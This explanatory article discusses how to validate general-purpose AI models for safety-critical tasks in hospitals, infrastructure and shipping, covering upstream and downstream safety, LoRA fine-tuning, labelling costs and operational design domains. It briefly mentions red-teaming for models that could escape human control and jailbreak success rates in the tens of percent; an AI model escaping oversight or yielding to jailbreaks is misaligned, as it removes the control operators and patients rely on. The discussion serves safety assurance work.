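# Task-specific validation of general AI models in safety-critical operations

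## General-purpose models in safety-critical work

Task-specific validation means showing, with evidence, that an AI model is fit for a particular job in the conditions where people will use it. It has become more necessary as general-purpose models have spread, since an organisation can give these models a new job by describing it in words. Being easy to set up is not evidence that a model will be safe where a mistake could injure someone, such as in a hospital or a waterworks.

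### General models and single-task models

A general-purpose model, sometimes called a foundation model, is an AI model that is trained on broad data and that people can use for many tasks its developer did not build it for. The most familiar kind is the large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, which generates a reply to an instruction in ordinary language. Usually one organisation, the supplier, trains the model and provides it to others, and another, the deployer, uses it in its own operations.

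A fault detector is an older, single-task kind of model. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other government agencies, gives a fictional example in which a plant operator wants 30 days' warning before a generator fails. The model would predict failures from sensor readings and maintenance records. The operator would judge it by whether it cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, with false alarms rare enough that staff do not tire of them. The people involved know the model's inputs, outputs and criteria for success before anyone builds it.

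A deployer can use the same language model to summarise a generator's maintenance log today and draft replies to customers tomorrow, and the supplier will not have tested it specifically for either job. Its output is free text, so nobody can list every way an answer might be wrong. Engineers also usually build in some randomness, as CISA points out, so the same input does not always produce the same response.

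General-purpose and specialised models overlap in practice. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes three routes to a working application: developers can derive a specialised tool from a general model or build one with more traditional machine learning, or users can apply the general model directly. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) suggested that general models were capable enough for organisations to choose them over custom-built systems for narrow jobs.

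### Hazards, verification and validation

An operation is safety-critical if an error in it can cause death, injury, or serious damage to property or the environment. CISA's examples include controlling a dam, treating wastewater and automating the flow of road traffic. The term describes the work rather than the software, so the same model is in safety-critical use when it summarises test results that a doctor will act on, but not when it tidies the wording of a staff newsletter.

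A hazard is a situation that could lead to harm. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a syringe pump running at the wrong dose rate. Safety engineers trace a hazard like this back to its possible technical or human causes, down to basic faults such as a sticking valve. Then they add controls until the risk is acceptable.

Verification means showing that a system meets its written specification. For example, an engineer sets an infusion pump to 5 millilitres an hour and measures whether it delivers that rate within the stated tolerance. Validation means showing that the system does what its users need in real conditions. For the pump, this means showing that nurses on a night shift, working from the hospital's own prescriptions, give patients the right dose. A pump could pass verification but fail validation, for instance because its keypad makes it easy to enter 50 instead of 5.0.

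Experience in aviation suggests that checking the requirements is harder than verifying that software meets them. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification. They trace the failures to requirements validation, in which engineers check that the safety requirements deal with every hazard, and to the steps that feed into it. Their example is the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which involved automatic flight-control software called MCAS. The developers had not dealt with the likelihood and hazards of a fault in a single sensor. Software can meet its specification and still cause a crash if the specification omits a hazard. The problem is greater with a general-purpose model, because no specification for the particular task exists until the deployer writes one.

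### Upstream and downstream safety

"AI safety" can refer to two different activities, which McDermid and colleagues at the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy call upstream and downstream safety. Upstream safety concerns a model's general capabilities, apart from any one application. Suppliers ask whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack or escape human control. They test for these risks with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, and with red teaming, in which experts try to make the model misbehave. Downstream safety concerns a system in the setting where it is used. It is the older discipline, dating from around 1950, and has traditionally dealt with physical harm.

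The York researchers illustrate the downstream view with one humanoid robot in two workplaces. In a care home, the robot may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so the controls include a limit on the force it can apply and close attention to the integrity of its control software. In a factory, the people at risk are more likely to be maintenance staff, so the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before maintenance and switch it back on from a safe distance.

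Testing the robot by itself could not have produced those two lists, because the differences between them come from the buildings and the people. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that safety is a property of a system together with its environment, and that the hazards are all in the environment. For this reason, the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers but does not certify software separately, considering it only as part of a specific function of a specific aircraft. The general quality of the software still matters, but it does not establish that the aircraft is safe. Similarly, the supplier of a general-purpose model does not know the environment in which the model will be used, so it can hardly analyse the hazards or write the safety requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that application developers must do this work.

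A supplier could try to get round the difficulty by analysing every likely use in advance. The car industry has a procedure like this for components, called "safety element out of context". McDermid and colleagues report that it is difficult even for an electric motor, and more complex than analysing one actual design, because the analysis has to cover every arrangement, such as a motor at each wheel or a single motor on the rear axle. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor, so analysing them all in advance would probably be harder still.

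The two kinds of safety work also involve very different failure rates. Downstream targets can be as strict as one unsafe failure in a million operations or hours of use. Upstream evaluations of late-2024 models reported that jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its safeguards, succeeded at rates in the tens of percent. McDermid and colleagues do not call this gap decisive either way, because its importance depends on the use. For a note-drafting tool that only hospital staff can reach, jailbreaks may pose little risk compared with misheard drug names, and a supplier could halve the jailbreak rate without reducing those errors.

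Upstream results do help a deployer who knows how to use them. For example, AI models are known to have a general weakness: they can do worse when conditions differ from those in their training data. The York researchers turn that weakness into concrete questions for a self-driving car that moves from France to Germany. They ask whether the road signs differ, whether matching signs mean the same thing, and whether those signs are the same size, so that the car can detect them from the same distance. A deployer can draw such questions from upstream work, but needs someone who knows the roads to answer them.

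### Where general models are at work

How much a deployer needs to know depends heavily on how the model's output is used. In an advisory use, a person reads the output and decides what to do, while in a direct use, the output triggers an action without a person's prior approval. CISA makes a similar distinction between passive and active AI, and urges caution with active systems because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

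Hospitals have the best-documented uses, most of them advisory. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of US physicians reported using AI for at least one purpose in their practice. The most common use was summarising medical research and standards of care (39%), while 30% used AI to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 17% used it to help with diagnosis. The survey covered all kinds of AI tools, though summarising and drafting are typical uses of language models. In November, *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reported on another survey, which found that use had risen sharply over the year, including for clinical decisions, although physicians worried about accuracy.

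Whole institutions are adopting AI as well. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) examined tools that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note for the clinician to review. Among the 2,784 US hospitals that use health records from Epic, the country's largest vendor, 62.6% belonged to a health system that had adopted such a tool or was installing one by June 2025. In July 2026, Sheba Medical Center in Israel signed a broader deal with OpenAI for ChatGPT for Healthcare. According to Pennic (2026), in *Sheba Medical Center Partners with OpenAI in First International ChatGPT for Healthcare*, the deal covers clinical, research and operational teams. Under a deal like this, one model is used for many tasks, each with its own hazards.

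A pilot in the US state of Utah is moving towards direct use of an AI system to renew patients' existing prescriptions. The company Doctronic runs the system, which Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) describes as based on a large language model. The pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), and the state has agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic while the company keeps to the contract. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars the system from issuing new prescriptions, handling controlled substances or changing treatment plans. Physicians check its decisions in the first phase. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal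 in 72% of cases and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The sample was small, the physicians were Doctronic's own, and a disagreement does not necessarily mean that the renewal would have caused harm.

Managed Healthcare Executive reports that the company's founders became convinced their system could renew prescriptions safely after a study of urgent-care telehealth visits. In that study, the system reached the same diagnosis as clinicians in four out of five cases and chose a matching treatment plan in 99%. Treating a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a long-term drug. Evidence about the second task began to accumulate in the first phase of the pilot, when doctors looked at each renewal.

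In power and water, general models are mostly used away from the machinery. CISA describes a plant's computer systems as a stack of layers. Predictive models built for a specific task typically work in the lower layers, close to sensors and controllers, while language models typically work in the business layers at the top, sometimes on data exported from the plant. CISA advises that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in such plants. General models may be moving closer to the machinery, however. OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things* lists dashboards for control systems and real-time load management among infrastructure operators' uses of AI, and reports that operators have recently adopted decision-support tools that combine several AI agents.

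Transport has a similar mixture. HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure* describes operators using AI to coordinate traffic and predict disruptions, though much of that need not involve a general model. *What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025) reports general-purpose AI in autonomous driving, where it explains the vehicle's decisions in real time. Military uses are also mixed, since a model might condense field reports for a staff officer or its output might steer a drone.

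Safety engineers are wary of giving general-purpose models direct control. Alexander (2026), in *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens*, warns that using generative AI to control medical treatment or turn spoken instructions into a car's movements could be extremely dangerous, because it offers almost none of the guarantees that safety-critical software depends on. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue for firm limits on the autonomy of AI in infrastructure because such systems cope badly with cascading failures and crises beyond their training. Advisory use also carries risks, since a model can invent a plausible reading or leave out a vital one, and an operator who has come to rely on it may miss the error.

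### Adoption and safeguards

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky argue in *Load-Bearing* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 3 December 2026) that US infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard against the risks. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet; those utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They argue that the stakes are higher now. A model's failure at a bank may cause a needless fraud alert, whereas the failure of an AI-enabled control system at a utility could cut off power or water. They also expect AI to displace workers gradually, which would leave fewer people able to step in when something goes wrong. They want remedies now, before changing course becomes too expensive.

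Their argument covers AI of all kinds. For general-purpose models in power and water, it is best read as a warning about future use, since most language models are still far from controlling equipment. The gap between use and evidence is easier to see in hospitals. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* found that most hospitals using Epic had adopted AI note-drafting tools, but most research on the tools had measured things like the time clinicians spend on paperwork, and the effects on safety and patients still needed study.

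Not using a model can also cause harm. Earlier research cited in the same study estimated nearly two hours of documentation for every hour of direct clinical time, which contributes to burnout and so to medical errors. A hospital that declines a useful tool leaves those errors in place, but installing it because of a supplier's general tests, or good results at another hospital, may replace them with errors the hospital has not yet looked for. Deployers therefore have to decide what they must know about a model's performance on their specific task before relying on it.

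## How cheaper labelling and customisation widen who can deploy AI

### The older way to build a model

Suppose a hospital wants software to pick out urgent messages from patients so that a nurse can read them first. Until a few years ago, the developers would have collected several thousand old messages and had clinicians label each one urgent or routine. They would then have trained a model on these examples, adjusting the numbers inside it (its weights, or parameters) until its answers matched the clinicians' labels. They would have had to repeat much of this work whenever the hospital changed its definition of "urgent" or patients began writing about a new disease.

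Labelling was often the main expense, and in some fields it still is. Cook and Klawa (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of AI*, write that it takes up most of the development time and budget in many AI programmes. Both work in the labelling industry and so have a commercial interest in the claim, but labelling is clearly expensive when it requires expertise. Almost anyone can label a clear photograph of an airliner, but a rare surveillance aircraft half hidden on a desert airstrip needs a specialist. Medical labels usually need a clinician, who could otherwise be seeing patients.

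Labelling was expensive, but it also gave teams material for testing. A team with 5,000 labelled messages could hold back 1,000 from training and test the finished model on those. The test might be poor, but the team had to collect the material for it in order to build the model. A hospital that sets up a general-purpose model with a written instruction has no such material unless it collects some separately.

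### How each cost fell

The biggest change was in pretraining, in which a developer trains a model on a broad task before anyone adapts it to a narrow one. Developers had long done this with labelled data, for example by training a model to sort a million labelled photographs and then adapting it to recognise new kinds of object. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) explains that the cost of labels limited this approach. Self-supervised learning avoids that limit by taking the answers from the data itself. A program hides a word in a sentence and the model predicts it. The hidden word is the correct answer, so nobody has to write a label. In a common variant, the model predicts the next word. A model that does this well across a vast range of text picks up patterns that are useful for many other tasks.

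Pretraining is still very expensive. It requires large computer clusters and internet-scale text, and Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026) note in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* that only a small number of organisations can do it. Most deployers do not pay for it directly. Schneider explains in *Foundation models in brief* (2022) that they can adapt a supplier's model with little or no labelled data.

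Prompting made it possible to adapt a model to a new task without labelled training examples. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as its predecessor. It could attempt a new task from a description in ordinary language, an ability that Bommasani and colleagues say nobody had specifically trained for or anticipated. Giving a model only an instruction is called zero-shot use, and adding a few worked examples is called few-shot prompting. A hospital that sorts patient messages could write that a message is urgent if it mentions chest pain, trouble breathing or thoughts of suicide, then add five sample messages with the right answers. The model's weights do not change, so if the hospital later redefines "urgent", someone edits the instruction and the new version can be running within minutes.

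A pretrained model has no information about a hospital's patients and little about its local procedures. Retrieval-augmented generation supplies that information. When a user asks a question, software searches the hospital's documents and copies relevant passages into the prompt before the model answers. When a procedure changes, staff replace a document instead of retraining the model. But the answer also depends on the search, so a missing or badly scanned document can cause even a good model to give a wrong answer.

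Some tasks still need labelled examples, and models can now do much of the labelling. In pre-labelling, a model proposes a label and a person corrects it. Cook and Klawa cite a study of one such tool in which people labelled images two to six times faster than by hand, with equal quality. They also describe a method that trains object detectors with no new human labels, by combining the outputs of several general models that handle both images and text. Choosing which examples people label can also reduce costs. In *LabelBench*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained a pretrained image model on both labelled and unlabelled pictures, and requested human labels only for the pictures likely to teach it most. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, this cut labelling costs by about 75% compared with choosing pictures at random.

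Model-generated labels are riskier in a test than in training. If a model labels the hospital's test messages and the hospital then scores the same model against those labels, the model will look nearly perfect whatever its faults. Human labels can cause a milder form of this problem. Cook and Klawa cite an audit of widely used test sets that found errors in more than 3% of labels on average. Larger models sometimes looked more accurate than smaller ones because they had learned to reproduce systematic errors in the labels.

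### Low-rank fine-tuning

When prompting does not work well enough, a deployer can fine-tune a model by training it further on examples of the task. Li and colleagues give a rule of thumb that adjusting every weight takes 16 gigabytes of memory per billion parameters. Even a fairly small model of 8 billion parameters therefore needs about 128 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer's graphics card has.

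Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of that cost. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving the original weights alone and training a small correction to them. Most of a language model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. Take one such matrix, W, with d rows and k columns. Full fine-tuning can change all d × k of its numbers. LoRA instead uses

W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r, the rank, is a small number that the developer chooses. Multiplying B by A gives a matrix the same size as W, but the two thin matrices contain only r(d + k) numbers between them.

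Full fine-tuning of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix adjusts 16,777,216 numbers. With a rank of 8, LoRA adjusts 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. Training starts with B set to zero, so BA is zero and the model behaves exactly as it did before, and it then changes only A and B. Afterwards the developer can permanently add the correction BA to the original matrix W, so that the adapted model runs as fast as the original, or keep the correction in a separate file and swap it for another when the task changes.

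Restricting the correction this way also limits what the model can learn. Hu and colleagues hypothesised that adapting a model to a task requires changes in only a few independent directions, so a low rank is enough. In their GPT-3 example, a correction took up 35 megabytes and a full copy of the model 350 gigabytes. An organisation could therefore store the model and corrections for 100 tasks in about 354 gigabytes, instead of 35,000 gigabytes for 100 full copies. Li and colleagues report that an individual can now fine-tune a model of 7 billion parameters on one consumer graphics card. Medical researchers took up the method early. *Towards Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* (2024) used a rank of 8 to adapt a model with 13 billion parameters, training less than 1% of its weights.

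Whether LoRA works as well as full fine-tuning depends on the task, so deployers have to measure it on their own. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) summarises earlier comparisons, including one of more than 100 language tasks in which LoRA scored about two points lower on average. In another, LoRA at ranks 16 and 64 also fell short, and a rank of 256 closed the gap for only one of two kinds of training. *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (2026) found no clear difference between adapting 0.26% of a large vision model's weights and retraining all of them. The measured difference was 0.018 in favour of full retraining, with an uncertainty of 0.060, so either approach could be better.

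### Price and access

The price of running a model has fallen even faster than the cost of adapting one. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an article for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has dropped about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, it cost about $0.30 a question to score 75% on a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, a newer model did as well for $0.0004 a question.

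It is uncertain exactly how fast the price of using AI models is falling. Roodman and Bye used benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found that the price of a given score falls fastest when models first reach it. Other estimates differ widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the cost of a correct answer fell about 3-fold a year on one mathematics test and about 25-fold on another. Prices are falling quickly by all these estimates. For many deployers, the fee for using a model is already a small part of a project's cost.

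Access has also widened because some of the best models are open-weight, meaning that their suppliers publish the weights. Organisations can download these models, run them on their own computers, keep confidential data on site and fine-tune them as they like. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far they trail the best publicly available closed models by finding when a closed model first reached the same score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the typical gap at about four months. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best models that run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less.

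A gap of a few months between models on a general index will matter little to most hospitals or water companies, which often take longer than that to approve new software. The index also does not measure how well a model does their particular work.

### A hospital assistant in Brussels

Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, used an open-weight model to build an assistant for its staff (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records*). Doctors had asked above all for easier access to information. Emergency physicians, for example, spent an average of 20 minutes per patient going through the records before a consultation.

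The team ran the model Qwen3-235B on the hospital's own server. The server cost $400,000, though the hospital also uses it for other projects, and the team estimates that a lighter model would need hardware costing less than $50,000. They adapted the model through prompting and retrieval. For each question, the software adds the patient's age, allergies, chronic conditions and medicines to the prompt, followed by up to 20 documents from the hospital's records, within a limit of 50,000 characters. It can also fetch recent documents from a regional health network and search the medical literature. The assistant lists its sources next to each answer so doctors can open and check them.

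Much of the work before release concerned privacy, law and access. The hospital completed a data protection assessment and limited the assistant to records the user was already allowed to see. It notified the Belgian medicines agency and declared the assistant a class IIa medical device, a category below the highest-risk ones. The ethics committee classified the project as a practice study, so the hospital could go live without a formal clinical trial protocol. Doctors from several specialties helped design the assistant and reviewed it in a test environment during a one-hour session. When the hospital has a new or fine-tuned model, it tests the model on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and on its own standard tasks, and then a group of doctors tries it in real work before everyone gets it.

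In the one-month pilot, 28 senior physicians from nine specialties held 482 conversations with the assistant. Eighteen used it daily, while five gave up after trying it. They rated only 47 of the 815 answers they could have rated, 25 positively and 22 negatively. One doctor reported that it seemed to confuse preventive and therapeutic doses of blood thinners, and another found that it misread parts of a bleeding-risk score. It also missed pathology results because the hospital's system had not indexed them correctly. Doctors reported only one invented statement, that a patient was being considered for palliative care, and it happened to be true. The assistant also suggested tuberculosis, which the team had not considered, as a cause of one patient's low oxygen.

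The hospital then opened the assistant to all its physicians, nurses and students. Between 8 May and 13 October 2025, 1,028 people used it in 14,910 conversations, and about half of them used it at least once a week. Most wanted to find information, summarise records or write notes, but 1,643 conversations (11%) asked for help with clinical decisions. Users rated fewer than 1% of the answers, 90 positively and 100 negatively. Because users chose which answers to rate, these figures don't give an error rate.

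Griot and colleagues studied whether the assistant was feasible and whether people would use it. They deliberately did not measure clinical outcomes or time saved, which they thought would need a controlled study, so the study cannot show whether patients were better or worse off. Their paper also gives no measured rate of omissions or factual errors for either the pilot or the wider release. The researchers were concerned about the lack of feedback, and suggested checking random samples of conversations and using other models to detect unsafe answers.

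### Why deployment can outrun validation

Saint-Luc took more care than the law or the technology strictly forced it to in some respects, such as showing the sources of every answer. It still had more than a thousand people using the assistant without a published error rate for any of its tasks. The general argument that this can happen has four steps:

1. Adapting a general-purpose model to a new task has become cheap.
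2. Organisations without machine-learning or safety staff can therefore deploy one.
3. The evidence needed to show that a system is safe depends on what its errors could do, and not on what it cost to build.
4. An organisation can therefore put a system to work before it has that evidence.

Adapting a general model costs less than earlier methods did, but it is not cheap. Saint-Luc had to connect the assistant to its record system, extract text from awkward files, and use a server that most hospitals could not afford. Difficult tasks may also still need fine-tuning on expert-labelled examples. But the hospital did not have to pay clinicians to label thousands of cases for each task, and it could add another task without starting again.

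Saint-Luc is a poor example of an organisation without specialists, because its team included researchers who study language models and could consult lawyers, a data protection officer and a security team. A small clinic would more likely rent a model or buy a finished product, which would require even less technical skill. The seller could also provide safety expertise, but it would not know the clinic's own patients and routines, and a model can be set up by instruction without the clinic supplying that knowledge.

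It is hard to dispute that the evidence a system needs should depend on its expected harm. That harm depends on how often people use the system, how often it fails and how serious the failures are, not on what it cost to build. If a tool marks a message about a heart attack as routine, the patient is in the same danger whether the hospital spent $500 or $5 million on the tool. A tool for a harmless job needs little evidence, however much it cost.

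Cost can affect what risk is acceptable, since a cheap tool may provide a benefit that nobody could otherwise afford. Some evidence from other users of the same model may also apply. If a million people have used a model to summarise text, a hospital can reasonably expect fluent summaries, but it knows much less about how often those summaries will leave out a drug allergy recorded in a scanned letter.

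Two studies of Dutch hospital summaries show the difference in effort between using a model and validating it. In *Quality and efficiency of integrating customised large language model-generated summaries*, 42 physicians wrote summaries of 50 patient records, a model summarised the same records, and 10 other physicians evaluated the results. Assessing one task at one hospital therefore took the time of 52 physicians. Nadalini et al. (2026) reported a nine-week pilot in which a model drafted 379 discharge summaries. Clinicians copied text from the drafts in 58.5% of admissions. Collecting that figure took little of their time because it came from normal use. It shows that they found the text useful but does not measure how much of it was correct.

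### Objections to the argument

There is good evidence that the older, narrow products were often badly validated too. Cook and Klawa cite research on "data cascades", in which early labelling mistakes spread through a project and produce a system that passes validation but fails in use. A hospital that held back 1,000 messages for testing could easily have chosen an unrepresentative set, with all the messages coming from one clinic or from before a pandemic. It would therefore be a mistake to compare general-purpose models with older products on the assumption that the older ones were all tested properly.

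Narrow products were easier to check. A message sorter gives one of two answers, so a hospital can count how many urgent messages it misses. Saint-Luc's assistant was harder to check because it could respond to almost any question about a patient, and its users gave it tasks as different as summarising a history and suggesting a diagnosis. A poorly tested message sorter also affects only the sorting of messages, while users can put a general assistant to new work by asking it a new question.

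Cheap models can reduce the cost of testing as well as adaptation. A model can propose labels for people to correct, write unusual test messages and compare thousands of summaries with their source records. At current prices, a team can rerun a large test every time it edits a prompt, which few hospitals could have afforded in 2023. Deployers should use these savings, but they are smaller for testing than for adaptation. Prompting can remove the need for expert labels in adaptation, while a trustworthy test still needs some answers that experts have checked independently, and more of them for stricter safety claims. Models that help with testing may also fail on the same cases as the model under test.

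Perhaps the most serious objection to requiring validation is that it could leave some people with no tool at all. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market for such software. It also describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a phone signal. Groups like these could not pay for a large validation study, and if regulators or funders demanded one before anyone could use the tool, the farmers would probably go without a diagnosis.

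This objection is strong when users would otherwise have no help and can notice and recover from a mistake. A farmer who doubts a diagnosis can look at the other plants, or treat a few of them first. The objection is weaker when a new tool replaces a check that already works. If a nurse reads every message within an hour, software that moves some messages to the bottom of the queue has to do better than the nurse, and the hospital needs evidence that it does, even if the software is free.

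These objections show that the gap between deployment and validation varies, but not that validation will keep up with deployment. A deployer can narrow the gap by choosing a limited task, using cheap models to help with the tests and keeping existing checks in place until the results are available. It can also do none of this, since the model will produce plausible answers whether or not it has been validated.

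### Shared models and inherited defects

Cheap adaptation also leads many different applications to rely on the same few models, an effect Bommasani and colleagues call homogenisation. They reported in 2021 that almost all the leading language systems were already adaptations of a handful of foundation models. Schneider adds that the models may share training data and come from a small number of organisations.

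Two hundred hospitals might once have each trained a message sorter on their own data, and each sorter would have made somewhat different mistakes. Today they might write 200 prompts for three models. If one of those models tends to misread how some patients describe chest pain, every hospital that uses it starts with that defect. A hospital can reduce the problem with a better prompt or fine-tuning, but only if it knows about it. Low-rank fine-tuning does not remove the original weights, and the correction may do little for kinds of message that were missing from the hospital's examples.

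Sharing a model also has advantages. The 200 separate sorters might have been worse on average, particularly at small hospitals with little data. When a supplier improves a model, every application that moves to the new version can benefit, and a hospital that discovers a defect can warn the others. Bommasani and colleagues thought homogenisation could bring enormous gains in fields where data for a particular task is scarce, but warned that adapted models inherit the flaws of the model they are built on. Partly for that reason, they wanted deployed models to undergo much more rigorous testing and auditing than research models.

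Homogenisation can also weaken the common precaution of using a second model to check the first. Two models from different suppliers may have learned from much of the same text, so both may miss the same unusual description of a heart attack. A hospital that wants to rely on their agreement has to measure how often both are wrong on the same message, using messages its own clinicians have labelled.

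## Defining the task, the conditions of use and the acceptable risk

### A claim to test

Before anyone can validate a model, someone has to specify its task, the conditions in which it will be used, and how often it may fail. General-purpose models do not come with this specification, and without it nobody can test a claim such as "the model is accurate".

The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, argues that military AI can be evaluated only for specific uses and settings. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) considers it unproductive to insist on first evaluating a general model for every conceivable task.

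Without a precise claim, even a large test can measure the wrong thing. In *Llamarine*, Nguyen, Phan and colleagues (2025) adapted a general model with 70 billion parameters to maritime navigation, using 117 books, 901 research papers and about 56,000 generated question-and-answer pairs. They report that the adapted model outperforms commercial models in trajectory planning, risk assessment and compliance with maritime rules. But in their test of 1,065 questions, OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o graded the answers on six qualities: clarity, practicality, brevity, logical flow, suitability for expert readers and use of examples. Llamarine scored 24.76 in total, and the best commercial model scored 22.08.

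Those six qualities do not include correctness, and the grading did not check routes against a chart. In one sample answer, Llamarine advised treating a closest approach of under 0.5 nautical miles as a close-quarters situation. A grader looking for specific examples would reward that figure whether or not it suited the ship. GPT-4o also wrote most of the answers Llamarine was trained on, so the high marks may partly reflect a shared style.

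### Intended use

To illustrate a testable claim, suppose a shipping company fine-tunes a language model to draft voyage plans for a 120-metre coastal cargo ship. The company, ship and figures are invented, but the task is realistic. McDermid and colleagues mention language models fine-tuned to plan voyages for autonomous vessels. *Maritime Mission Planning for Unmanned Surface Vessel using Large Language Model* (2025) describes a system in which GPT-4 turns written instructions into a mission plan, while separate software handles the detailed path and steering.

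Seafarers already agree on what a voyage plan contains. Under the *Guidelines for voyage planning* (2000) from IMO, the UN agency for shipping, a plan covers the voyage from berth to berth. It shows the route on up-to-date charts, safe speeds, where the ship turns and the minimum clearance under the keel in shallow water. It also includes contingency plans for reaching deep water or a port of refuge. The master (the ship's captain) approves the plan before departure.

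An intended use is a written statement of the task, the users, the inputs and the decisions that the output may affect. For the invented ship, it might read:

> The model drafts a berth-to-berth voyage plan before departure. The navigating officer checks the draft and the master approves it. The inputs are the two ports, the departure time, the ship's draught, official charts, tide tables, navigational warnings and the weather forecast. The draft may affect the route, the speed and the time of departure. The model does not steer the ship or change the plan under way.

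The final sentence rules out uses that officers might otherwise gradually adopt. Asking the model for a way round a storm while at sea would be a new use, and tests of plans drafted in port provide little evidence about it. Letting the ship follow a plan that no officer had approved would also be a new use. According to DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026), a voluntary code for autonomous ships that IMO adopted in May requires a risk assessment even if a crew is on board and only one function is autonomous.

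### Operating conditions

The operational design domain is the set of conditions under which a system is meant to work and has been shown to work. The term comes from self-driving vehicles. SAE J3016, a standard for driving automation, defines it as the conditions a driving system is designed for, including weather, geography, time of day and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features (quoted in Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025, *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*). That definition covers only design, but a deployer also needs evidence that the system works in those conditions. A company that has tested its model only on summer voyages should therefore treat winter as outside the domain until it has tested winter voyages too.

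The domain for the voyage planner might be:

- **Ship:** a draught of 4.5 to 6.5 metres and no dangerous cargo.
- **Waters:** 14 listed ports and the routes between them, free of ice.
- **Information:** official charts and warnings updated within the past 24 hours.
- **Weather:** forecast waves no higher than 4 metres.
- **Request:** a standard form, completed in English at least six hours before departure.

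The intended use describes the model's job, and the domain describes the conditions in which the model does it. Either can change without the other. If the company sends the ship through ice, the job is the same but the conditions are outside the domain. If the company uses the model to set exercises for cadets, the conditions may be the same but the job is new, with different users and different consequences when the model makes a mistake.

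A list of separate limits can still miss dangerous combinations of conditions. The ship might be safe when fully loaded in calm water or lightly loaded in 4-metre waves, but hit the bottom if it crossed a shallow bar fully loaded in those waves. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, therefore distinguish a domain's taxonomy, the list of parameters and their ranges, from its ontology, which describes how the parameters affect one another. They note that engineers can often state the ranges easily but find many of the relationships almost impossible to define in advance.

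Khlaaf proposed extending the operational design domain from vehicles to AI in general. She argued that general models had become impossible to assess because nobody had limited the number of applications, and therefore risks, to consider. Her version has five categories: the application; the users and other people involved; the "vector", meaning the part of the system where a hazard arises, such as a sensor or the training data; protected characteristics such as age and race; and assets such as data and equipment. An assessor asks what hazards could arise from combinations of these categories and, for a general model, repeats the exercise for each intended use.

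One of Khlaaf's examples is a skin-cancer classifier whose training data did not properly represent some groups of patients. It may miss cancers on darker skin. Khlaaf rates hazards by severity, from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor), and by frequency, from A (frequent) to E (improbable). She rates this hazard 2B, which means critical and probable. The developers then keep adding safeguards and rating the hazard again until no unacceptable risk remains.

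Khlaaf's framework is more useful for finding hazards than for setting limits. Software can check whether the forecast waves are under 4 metres before it accepts a request, but it cannot check broad terms such as "users" or "assets" in the same way. Her framework also requires estimating how often each hazard will occur, which she acknowledges is an unsolved problem for AI systems.

### Setting the limits

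Engineers can derive measurable limits by working backwards from a hazard. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance did this for a self-parking car. They started with the danger of hitting a pedestrian and traced it back to conditions such as poor light, fog and speed, using a fault tree, which is a diagram of the events that could combine to cause a hazard. They gave each condition units and ranges, measuring light in lux and fog in metres of visibility. They then refined the limits in simulated drives, using an algorithm that learned which combinations of conditions were safe.

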